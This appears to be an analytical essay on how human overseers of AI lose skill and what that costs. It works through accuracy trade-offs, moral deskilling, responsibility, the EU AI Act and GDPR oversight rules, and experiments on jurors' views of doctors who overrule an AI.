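None of this shows that training on careless approvals makes an AI's work harder to scrutinise, or that overseers then become even more careless. Researchers could test the first claim by training two copies of a model, one on approvals from the first half hour of overseers' shifts and the other on approvals from the last half hour. Rested experts could then compare how often each copy was right and how easily they could find its errors.

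Developers can also weaken the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before using them in training, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They also note a shift towards training on feedback from AI systems, and see it as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting AI. But if developers rely less on human approvals, approvals from tired overseers will also do less damage.

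### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, people can rely on a proof that they couldn't have found or followed themselves. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. An AI might write a proof so long that nobody will read it, but if the program accepts it, the theorem as written is true. Fatigue and fluent explanations don't affect the program's check.

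People must still judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. An AI could then correctly disprove the statement without showing anything about Fermat's theorem. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem. The program will accept a proof of any claim about whole numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3, because no such numbers exist.

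These mistakes lie in the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. The overseer therefore has less to check and can often manage it, but the task still takes skill. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up) gives 0, so a familiar formula may not mean what it appears to. Researchers could test this skill by planting errors in some theorems through removing a condition, leaving others intact, and counting how often mathematicians object to each kind.

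A mathematician can read a theorem's statement correctly and approve the proof without understanding why the theorem is true. The decision is highly reliable, but the mathematician gets no practice in proving theorems.

A programmer can sometimes have a program prove that code meets a written specification, and then only has to judge whether the specification is right. Few other jobs can be divided this way. For example, no program can prove from a patient's test results that they have lupus, because the results only make a diagnosis more or less likely.

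## If overseers lose skill but decisions stay good, has anything gone wrong?

Doctors can get worse at diagnosis while their patients still get the right diagnoses, because the AI makes up for the lost skill. Someone who thinks skill matters only for its effect on patients might say that nothing has gone wrong, but even they have a reason to keep doctors in practice, because skill lost now could lead to bad decisions in a few years. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that the loss can matter even if no bad decision ever follows.

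### What practice costs and what it buys

Imagine an AI that is right in 95% of cases. Its overseers change 1% of its right outputs to wrong ones and, while their skill is fresh, catch 60% of its errors. Overseen accuracy is then 97.05%. Now suppose their skill fades because they never work without the AI, until they catch only 20% of its errors. Accuracy falls to 95.05%, hardly better than the AI alone.

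The overseers could instead do a tenth of the cases without the AI. If they get 85% of those right, and this practice keeps their catch rate at 60%, they get 97.05% of the other cases right. Their overall accuracy is then about 95.85%.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No practice, skill still fresh | 97.05% | 91.2% |
| No practice, skill faded | 95.05% | 83.2% |
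| A tenth of cases done unaided | 95.85% | 90.6% |

At first, practice makes the results worse by 1.2 percentage points. It improves them only once the catch rate without practice drops below about 36%. If that rate falls steadily from 60% to 20% over four years, a hospital that insists on practice will have worse results for nearly two and a half years, and will take about five years from the start to make up for the extra errors. In the early years, a manager whose bonus depends on that year's results could raise accuracy by cancelling the practice.

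The AI may also get worse, perhaps because a new scanner produces images unlike those it learned from. If its accuracy falls to 80%, practised overseers make 74 more right decisions in every 1,000 than those whose skill has faded. That is about six times the number of right decisions that practice loses at the start. Practice therefore loses a few right decisions in ordinary years and gains many more in a bad one. It is more valuable if many hospitals use the same AI, because they would all get worse in the same week, whereas individual doctors make their mistakes at different times.

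These results depend heavily on how fast skill fades, which nobody has measured in people who only supervise AI. If the catch rate without practice levelled off at 40%, accuracy without practice would be 96.05%, and accuracy with practice would stay below that as long as the AI stayed at 95%. Practice would be worthwhile only if the AI's accuracy fell to 80% for more than about three weeks a year. If skill did not fade at all, practice would lower accuracy even in those weeks, from 91.2% to 90.6%. It is also not known whether practising on a tenth of cases is enough.

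An AI can also fail completely. A hospital needs only a few skilled people to notice that its AI has gone wrong, but to carry on without the AI, it needs enough of them to do all the work. A hospital with three good diagnosticians and 40 who are out of practice might discover the fault on Monday and still be unable to diagnose Tuesday's patients properly.

So someone who cares only about the quality of decisions can't conclude from one good year that the loss of skill is harmless. They would also need to know that the AI is likely to stay accurate, or that the hospital has another backup.

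### What is the human for?

Accurate decisions are only one reason to involve a human. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) distinguishes five purposes of human control. The right-hand column below adds what an overseer would probably need to be able to do for each.

| Purpose | What the overseer would need to do |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Catch enough errors to improve the results |
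| Responsibility and accountability | Understand a decision well enough to answer for it |
| Morality and dignity | Form their own judgement about the person affected |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Give people reasons that they can accept or challenge |
| Institutional stability | Be present, so that the public trusts the system |

When the purpose of oversight is safety, Davidovic thinks organisations should put the human wherever the evidence shows oversight works best. If the AI does better alone, there is no safety reason to have an overseer. When the purpose is institutional stability, an overseer with no skill may be enough. Davidovic's example is a human backup for a self-driving vehicle who makes no measurable difference to safety but reassures pedestrians. Losing skill would not defeat that purpose unless the pedestrians found out. The other purposes of oversight give more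 reason to think something can go wrong even when every decision is right.

### Moral skill

Some decisions take moral skill as well as technical skill. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, the ethicist Brian Green defines moral deskilling as losing the ability to make moral decisions because of a lack of experience and practice.

Shannon Vallor's *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) applies the idea to soldiers. Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practising them. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, and in doing so learns whom to tell, when and how. This practical knowledge is the moral skill. It doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but without it even a well-meaning person will often get things wrong. If machines decide when to use force, soldiers will no longer get that practice.

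*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre that illustrates what overseers might lose. In Afghanistan in 2004, villagers spotted Scharre's sniper team, and a girl of about five or six came out with some goats to report the team's position to Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war she counted as a combatant and the team could shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it.

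One of Vallor's arguments is about decision quality. She argues that overseers are fit to overrule a machine's decision only if they have made many similar decisions themselves and learned from the results. Someone who has a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or who supervises hundreds of drones at once, has little chance to learn. This is a reason to expect a low catch rate in the calculation above.

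Vallor also argues that losing moral skill would matter even if machines made equally good or better decisions. Vallor compares it to craft skill: people would regret it if nobody could make beautiful and useful things by hand any more, even if machines made all the goods anyone needed. Vallor thinks moral skill is worth far more than craft skill. The comparison is persuasive about regret but establishes little else. Many people are sorry that few shoemakers are left, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong to buy factory-made shoes.

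Vallor also points to benefits not captured by counting right decisions. Soldiers who see themselves as honourable professionals may show more restraint, even towards enemies, and may find it easier to rejoin civilian life. These are good reasons to care about soldiers' moral skill, but they concern its consequences, so someone who judges oversight by its results could accept them.

Hovd doubts that automation would destroy moral skill so easily, because people bring much of it from ordinary life. When American soldiers were massacring Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and villagers trying to escape. He came from a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and had been active in the scouts and the church. Hovd adds that if only war could teach people to judge the use of force, elected civilians would be unfit to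 oversee an army. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that virtue changes with technology but still matters, and cite the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine.

Hovd's reply is convincing about character but less convincing about the moral knowledge specific to a job. A kind and honest person who becomes a benefits caseworker may not realise that a claimant who has ignored three letters could be ill rather than careless. People learn such things from cases and colleagues. The Ukrainian example is also limited, because a pilot who still chooses the targets gets practice that someone who only approves a machine's choices does not get.

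### Paying attention when nothing goes wrong

Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that attention is a moral skill. People can go wrong in what they attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. They learn to do better through practice and other people's reactions, as a child learns not to stare at someone in a wheelchair.

In their example, a babysitter spends the whole evening looking at a phone and pays no attention to the child, who sleeps soundly. Nothing bad happens, and an attentive babysitter might have done nothing different, but Schuster and Lazar still consider the inattentive one negligent. An overseer who approves 500 correct benefit decisions without reading them seems negligent in the same way.

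But the babysitter is negligent largely because the parents are relying on someone to listen for the child. If they had installed a reliable monitor and told the babysitter to relax, they could hardly complain about the phone. Similarly, an overseer does wrong by not reading files if the agency has told claimants that a person reads every one. If the agency has openly said that software decides and staff check a sample, there is much less to object to.

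Schuster and Lazar write about the systems that choose what people see on social media, and they acknowledge that their evidence of harm to attention is indirect. They also worry about people who pay attention only where a system directs them. If you think of a depressed friend only when her posts appear in your feed, you will forget her when the feed stops showing them. A caseworker who reads only what the software highlights may similarly overlook what it leaves out, although this is again partly a worry about future mistakes.

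Overseers' loss of moral skill is therefore regrettable, but it is a weak reason to accept worse decisions for other people. Vallor accepts that any reduction in civilian deaths must count in favour of autonomous weapons, but would prefer to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate. Elsewhere, Vallor would use AI to show soldiers morally important facts about the battlefield.

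### Who can honestly take responsibility?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect an automated system and the people who built it by taking the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and other readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had also left a recurring fault unrepaired for weeks, and designers had built a control room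 that misled the operators.

Loss of skill can put an overseer in a similar position even when the displays work properly. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people are morally responsible if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about their situation and control their own actions. A radiologist who can no longer tell a good report from a bad one doesn't know enough, even if the screen shows the scan clearly.

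Suppose this radiologist has signed 5,000 AI-written reports, all of them correct, and the hospital tells patients that a radiologist takes responsibility for each one. No patient has suffered, but the hospital has told patients something untrue. It has also exposed the radiologist to blame for any error they could not have found. Some of that blame might be fair if the radiologist had turned down regular offers of training, but not if the hospital had never allowed time for practice.

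This argument succeeds, but it doesn't prove that the hospital must preserve the radiologist's skill. The hospital could instead take responsibility itself, or agree with the developer on how to share it. Davidovic notes that strict liability can make a system's owner legally responsible for its malfunctions without proof of fault. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making scapegoats of people for failures that are often outside their control, and recommends that the law assign responsibility according to what each arrangement lets the human do. An organisation can't fairly let overseers lose their skill and still hold them responsible for failing to catch errors.

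### When people want a human to decide

People may also object to an automated decision that they know is correct. Davidovic describes the argument that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, so a human must make the final decision in any attack. Similar reasons might apply to end-of-life care or social services, even where involving a human would not make the decision safer. Crootof and colleagues note that some Europeans regard human involvement as a fundamental right, but that dignity is hard to define and even harder to measure.

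An overseer with very little skill may be unable to satisfy this claim. Suppose a prisoner asks for parole, and a board member listens carefully but then follows the AI's recommendation because she can no longer tell a strong application from a weak one. The recommendation is right, but nothing the prisoner said could have persuaded her. If the prisoner had a right to a hearing, the board did not really provide one.

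Giving reasons takes skill too. Crootof and colleagues point out that people need reasons to decide whether to accept or contest a decision. They cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. A human who doesn't understand a decision can still make it seem more legitimate, but any explanation they give is made up afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* observes that European law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions but doesn't specify how to judge the quality of the review.

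The claim seems strongest when the decision depends on what a person deserves or on their own account of their life, as in the parole hearing. Someone with a suspected broken wrist probably cares much more about whether the X-ray is read correctly than about who reads it. Human judgement can also fail to show respect. Officials can be prejudiced or inconsistent, and treating similar people alike is one form of respect.

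It also belongs to the person affected, who can give it up. One patient might accept a slightly higher risk of error to have a doctor decide, while another might prefer the AI. The hospital would have no dignity-based reason to insist on a doctor for the second patient.

### Keeping the power to change course

An organisation that loses a skill can usually recover by finding people elsewhere who still have it. The accounting firm whose staff forgot how to manage fixed assets could have hired accountants who remembered. But if every firm had used the same software for 30 years, there might have been nobody to hire. Each firm saves money by leaving others to practise the skill, so it can disappear even though every firm would like someone to keep it.

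Without skilled people, it also becomes harder to know whether decisions are still good. In the study of chest X-rays by Agarwal and colleagues, the readings of five experienced radiologists were used as the correct answers. If no radiologist could read an X-ray unaided, researchers would have to wait for operations, biopsies or deaths to reveal the AI's mistakes, and some mistakes would never be found.

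The law could make it harder to go back. Crootof and colleagues write that Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau worry that medical AI could become good enough for courts to treat following its advice as the standard of care. A doctor who departed from that advice and harmed a patient would then be liable. Doctors would defer more, their skills would fade, and departing from the advice would become riskier still. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues thought this was some way off.

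In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, Rebecca Crootof (2019) raises the related concern that an AI deciding legal claims could make each decision correctly under existing law while the law itself went out of date. For example, if an AI settled every dispute over a rental deposit by following past cases, judges would stop hearing such disputes. Few people would then be well placed to notice that a rule had become unfair, or to work out a better one.

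Technology ethicist Charles Ess predicts a broader decline, in which AI gives people fewer chances to practise virtues that democratic citizens need. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, want schools, professional training and adult education to develop the capacity for oversight throughout society. They argue that good judgement will remain useful as the technology changes, whereas detailed safeguards need constant revision. Both arguments are plausible, but Ess offers a forecast and Xie and Cullen a theoretical framework, so neither shows how much capacity people are losing.

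Much of this concern is about the quality of decisions, though a single hospital's accuracy figures would not capture it. Part of it is also about freedom, because people who choose to use AI when they could manage without it have a freedom that people with no alternative lack, even if both groups are happy with the results.

The argument does not require every overseer to keep every skill. To test new systems and teach others, a country might need only a few hundred radiologists who regularly read scans alone, though it would need many more to cope without AI. The argument therefore gives a government or a profession a stronger reason to preserve skill than it gives any one hospital.

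### "Nobody misses mental arithmetic"

People do far less mental arithmetic now that they have calculators, and hardly anyone thinks this is a moral disaster. Calculators are faster and more accurate, and they leave people time for more interesting things. Vallor concedes that computers so far seem to have built as much skill as they have destroyed, by freeing office workers from filing and copying. Perhaps people will come to see unaided diagnosis the way they see long division, as a skill that was valued mainly because there was no alternative.

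This objection refutes the view that losing a skill is always bad. It also holds for any AI that is as dependable as a calculator. If the AI in the worked example were right 99.99% of the time, catching all its errors would raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, while having overseers do a tenth of the cases unaided would lower it by about 1.5 points. The programs that check mathematical proofs may already be dependable enough for people to stop checking each logical step themselves.

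Most AI that people oversee is less reliable than a calculator and harder to check. A calculator stays just as accurate when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients, and anyone who doubts its answer can check it on another calculator in seconds. An AI that gets 83% of complex diagnoses right is far more useful than a generalist working alone, but it still makes many mistakes that are hard to detect.

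Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete, and reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. AI is improving quickly, so that reply may not last in every field. They also argue that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. This second argument seems likely to hold for longer, because greater accuracy does not settle whose needs should come first.

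People who use calculators still need some skill. A nurse who types an extra zero when working out a dose should be able to see that the answer is absurd, but doesn't need to be good at long division to do so. This suggests that overseers of AI may also need only part of the skill they once had, though it is hard to know which part.

The comparison doesn't apply to parole hearings, because prisoners may think they have a right to have a human decide their case, whereas nobody thinks they have a right to have a human add up their restaurant bill.

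### "People will adapt"

A more moderate objection is that skills change rather than disappear. In an example from Schuster and Lazar, friends who live far apart and keep in touch by phone may get worse at reading each other's faces but better at hearing from a tone of voice that something is wrong. Overseers might likewise lose the ability to write a diagnosis from scratch while learning where the AI tends to fail.

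The objection is right that unaided performance is not the only skill that matters. Suppose the unaided accuracy of a hospital's overseers falls from 85% to 70%, but they still catch 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly change only 1% of its correct outputs. Decisions made with the AI are then as good as before, and the overseers have adapted. The hospital has lost something only if it needs them to work without the AI.

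Overseers may not adapt without help. Friends talking on the phone soon find out when they have misjudged each other's mood, but a radiologist may never learn which reports were wrong. An overseer who has spent a year learning one system's weaknesses may also have to start again when the developer replaces that system.

So the objection works as a prediction about some jobs, and an employer can test it by planting errors at intervals over a year or two. If overseers keep catching them at the same rate without raising more false alarms, there is little reason to worry about the old skill as far as everyday decisions are concerned. If the catch rate falls, the employer can't rely on overseers to adapt.

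### "Patients should not pay for doctors' practice"

The most serious objection is that some patients are put at greater risk for the benefit of others. In the worked example, a patient whose case is in the tenth decided without the AI has a 15% risk of a wrong decision, compared with about 3% with the AI and a skilled overseer. The patient bears this extra risk so that doctors will be better prepared to help other people, possibly years later, and may never know about it.

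KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* says that nobody should put a human in the loop if that makes the system less accurate. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Orly Lobel, who goes further and proposes prohibiting human involvement in some circumstances where it would introduce error and reduce the benefits of automation. Similarly, if a new drug were five times safer than an old one, a hospital could not justify giving a tenth of its patients the old drug just so that staff remembered how to use it.

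Having doctors practise without AI may put patients at extra risk, as training surgeons already does. But in surgical training that risk should be small, because an experienced surgeon normally stands beside the trainee and can step in. The comparison therefore justifies practice under supervision, but not switching off a much better AI and relying on the doctor's answer.

A better reply is that future patients matter too. If the AI slips to 80% after the doctors' skill has faded, the patients treated that year will be worse off because the doctors didn't practise on earlier patients. The conflict is then between two groups of patients, so a hospital can't settle it just by saying that patients come first. But in this example the harm to today's patients is certain, while the later harm depends on assumptions about how fast skill fades and how often the AI fails. A hospital would need good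 evidence for those assumptions before it could defend the extra risk to today's patients.

The strongest reply is that doctors can practise without affecting anyone's treatment. They could diagnose past cases whose outcomes the hospital already knows, and use the AI for all current patients. In the example, accuracy would stay at 97.05% if this practice worked as well as live cases, but it would require roughly a tenth more work. The objection would then no longer apply, although other patients may wait longer unless the hospital hires more staff.

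Doctors may not learn everything they need from past cases. Vallor doubts that simulations carry enough moral weight to develop virtue, and a doctor who knows that the patient went home months ago may examine the case less carefully. If some part of the skill can be preserved only through live cases, the hospital will have to decide whether that part is worth the risk to patients, and it should at least ask the patients who would bear that risk.

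## What does the law ask of overseers?

A law can require human oversight to achieve certain results, require overseers to have certain abilities, or merely require an overseer to be present. The main European rules mostly concern abilities. None of them sets a standard for results, such as a minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch, and none expressly requires employers to check that overseers keep their skill. Court cases also matter, because a doctor who expects to be blamed for overruling an AI has a reason not to.

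### Article 14 and the five abilities

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in recruitment, public benefits, border control and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 4 spells out the provider's task by listing five things the overseer must be able to do, rather than results that oversight must achieve.

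| The overseer must be able to | For a radiologist, this could mean |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Knowing that the software has learned only from scans of adults |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that an "all clear" on the screen makes a bleed easier to overlook |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a bleed |
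| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reporting a bleed that the software did not mark |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switching the software off after a faulty update |

The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider need not build all of them into every system. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing very specific demands, such as a stop button, with very vague ones, such as understanding the system's limits. They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input, although a radiologist who doesn't know which scans the software received may be unable to judge its answer. They expect that courts will have to work out what "effective" oversight means.

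It is unusual for a law to mention automation bias, and Sterz and colleagues find the mention out of place because many other biases can affect an overseer. It is also a weak safeguard, because a provider might comply by showing a warning on the screen, and people who know about a bias can still be affected by it.

The list also covers the tendency to rely too much on the AI but not the tendency to overrule it when it is right. An overseer could have all five abilities and still introduce more errors than they correct.

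For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two people who both trust the system too much would add little protection, and the article does not specify how accurate either of them must be.

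### Competent people and AI literacy

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This is again a test of abilities, but it is more demanding than Article 14 because the overseer must actually be competent. Under Article 14, a provider could supply excellent controls that nobody at the hospital knows how to use.

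Neither article applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the rules will cover a system already in use on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

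Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The 2026 amendments replaced this with a weaker duty, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement of the literacy rule began. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could therefore comply even if its overseers learned very little. The EU's stated reason for the change was that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

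### When does a person's involvement count?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can have such effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can usually still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

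Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The human involvement must be meaningful, so someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. Britain wrote a test of meaningful human involvement into its own version of the law in 2025. The ICO's recruiting manager, who only glances at the applicants marked red, therefore doesn't count.

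In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR may then apply even if a person at the lender makes the final decision.

The test therefore depends on the overseer's abilities and actions, but not on whether their involvement improves decisions. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) instead defines oversight as meaningful only if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. The paper comes from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS) and offers no legal interpretation.

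Oversight can meet one definition and not the other. A loan officer who studies every file but changes more good decisions than bad ones would probably pass the legal test and fail the EDPS's. Another officer might read only the 5% of files where the software's confidence is lowest and correct many errors there. That would improve the results, but the other 95% of applicants would still get a solely automated decision.

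The EDPS paper is more practical than the legislation about what overseers need from their employer. They need enough time for each case, working conditions that don't wear them out, and freedom to override the system without fearing for their jobs. Their training should include real examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that seeing failures first-hand reduces automation bias. It should also tell them which errors matter most. Blocking a legitimate payment annoys a bank customer, whereas missing a cancer in breast screening can be fatal. Overseers also need criteria for judging decisions that have no clear right answer. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises treating the system as if it were deciding alone.

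### Four conditions in a Polish job centre

Sterz and colleagues offer a more orderly test than the list in Article 14. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, four conditions that the Dagstuhl report also lists.

The EDPS describes a case that is a good test of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were supposed to supervise the algorithm and could officially change its classifications.

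The advisers formally had causal power, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An adviser whose manager had prohibited overrides had what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that exists in appearance only.

The advisers also had poor epistemic access. They had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system, and the way it presented its results made it hard to tell whether those results suited a particular person.

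It is harder to assess whether the advisers had self-control. Their excessive workloads could have left them too exhausted to concentrate, but an alert adviser with too little time for each client would have lacked knowledge rather than self-control.

An adviser who stopped correcting the algorithm to stay out of trouble was no longer acting mainly to protect clients, though nothing suggests that the advisers wished their clients ill. A manager's disapproval could therefore weaken advisers' intentions as well as their power.

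The exercise is useful because it points to different remedies. Better training, for example, would not have helped an adviser who was forbidden to override. But the conditions are limited because they require "sufficient" knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much that is, since it varies from job to job. Judging whether the Polish advisers knew enough would therefore have required measuring their results, by checking how many wrong classifications they caught.

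Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the AI Act. Items (a) and (c) of Article 14's list support epistemic access, and (d) and (e) support causal power and self-control. The Act has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, and this gap can matter. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had declared and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override it, but many processed notices without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy.

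Organisational goals also seem to affect people who aren't under such obvious pressure. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI than from a discriminatory one, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A law can't easily require good intentions, but it could ban employers from setting targets that reward overseers for agreeing with the AI.

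### Does any rule require skill to last?

Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring overseers to keep their skills. It requires them to "have" the necessary competence, and a court might read that as a continuing duty, so that a radiologist who had lost the skill would no longer qualify. But the article doesn't specify a test, a minimum score or how often to check competence. It requires deployers to monitor the AI system, but not the overseer.

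They must also keep the system's automatic logs, but the minimum period is only six months. An employer who deleted the logs after six months could not use them to discover that overseers had been catching fewer errors each year for three years.

Article 4 of the AI Act requires AI literacy, which is knowledge about AI, so it doesn't ensure that overseers keep their professional skills. A benefits caseworker could take a course on language models every year and still forget how to assess a disability claim. Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to be competent when they make a decision, but it sets out no procedure for checking that they still are.

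The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far overseers depend on the system and whether their training works, though this recommendation isn't binding. It gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, where an audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers had lost any skill. The law could require overseers to be retested, just as airline pilots have to pass regular checks to keep flying.

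### Should the law demand evidence first?

Ben Green objects to laws that require human oversight, partly because nominal overseers shield agencies from blame for flawed algorithms. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them. Even if they can't, an agency can answer any complaint about its algorithm by pointing out that a trained official makes the final decision.

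Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead.

At Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, nearly half of the fraud accusations were wrong even after human review. A rule about overseers' abilities might have led the agency to train its reviewers. Green's rule would instead have required the agency to test the system and its reviewers on old cases first, and a similar error rate in that test should have stopped the project.

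Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before settling what effective oversight is. They also cite cases in which people caught a machine's errors. In one, studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues, a technical fault produced some wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. This shows that oversight can work, but Green's proposal allows for that, since the hotline could have offered such results as its evidence.

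Another reply is that the alternative to weak oversight may be no oversight. Despite their mistakes, Michigan's reviewers probably spared many people a false accusation. That is a good reason to keep reviewers in a system that an agency will use anyway, but not a good reason to approve the system in the first place, which is the decision Green wants to change.

A more serious difficulty is that evidence from before adoption can't show how overseers will perform after two years of routine work. They may be most skilled and attentive during the trial. Green's proposal would work better if agencies had to repeat the test, which would also check whether overseers keep their skills, a check that European law lacks. Evidence about accuracy also isn't enough when part of the purpose is to give someone a hearing, as with parole.

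The EDPS accepts part of Green's argument. It warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that justifies using a defective algorithm, and it presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations test their overseers and publish the results. Neither idea is in the AI Act's articles on oversight.

### What jurors think of doctors who overrule an AI

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard an AI's output, but a doctor may hesitate to do so if it would make a lawsuit harder to defend. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for the news outlet Axios in November on experiments that suggest disagreeing with AI does make a lawsuit harder to defend. In the main experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, a team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public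 to act as jurors in hypothetical cases against a radiologist.

In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The researchers varied what participants heard about AI. The figures come from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What participants heard | Share who sided with the patient |
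|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its "all clear" is wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the other case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient's side when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment concerns doctors who mistakenly disagree with an AI. Participants may have had a sensible reason to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI found the bleed, since that suggests the bleed was visible. But the law gives no matching reward to a radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm and spares the patient needless treatment, because such cases don't reach court.

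Suppose the radiologist cared only about losing lawsuits and would normally order another scan if the chance of a bleed was at least 4%. Once an AI has flagged the scan, a missed bleed is about 1.3 times as likely to lead to a lost case, so by a rough calculation the threshold falls to about 3%. The change is small for one patient, but across thousands of false alarms it could lead to many unnecessary scans. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine".

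The pressure to agree with an AI may also extend to treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and had either followed or rejected an AI's advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults:

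| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated about 0.4 points better when they followed the AI's advice, whichever dose they gave, and about 0.3 points better when they gave the standard dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, these effects nearly cancelled out, so doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice. Doctors who rejected the advice were rated clearly worse only when the AI had recommended the standard dose.

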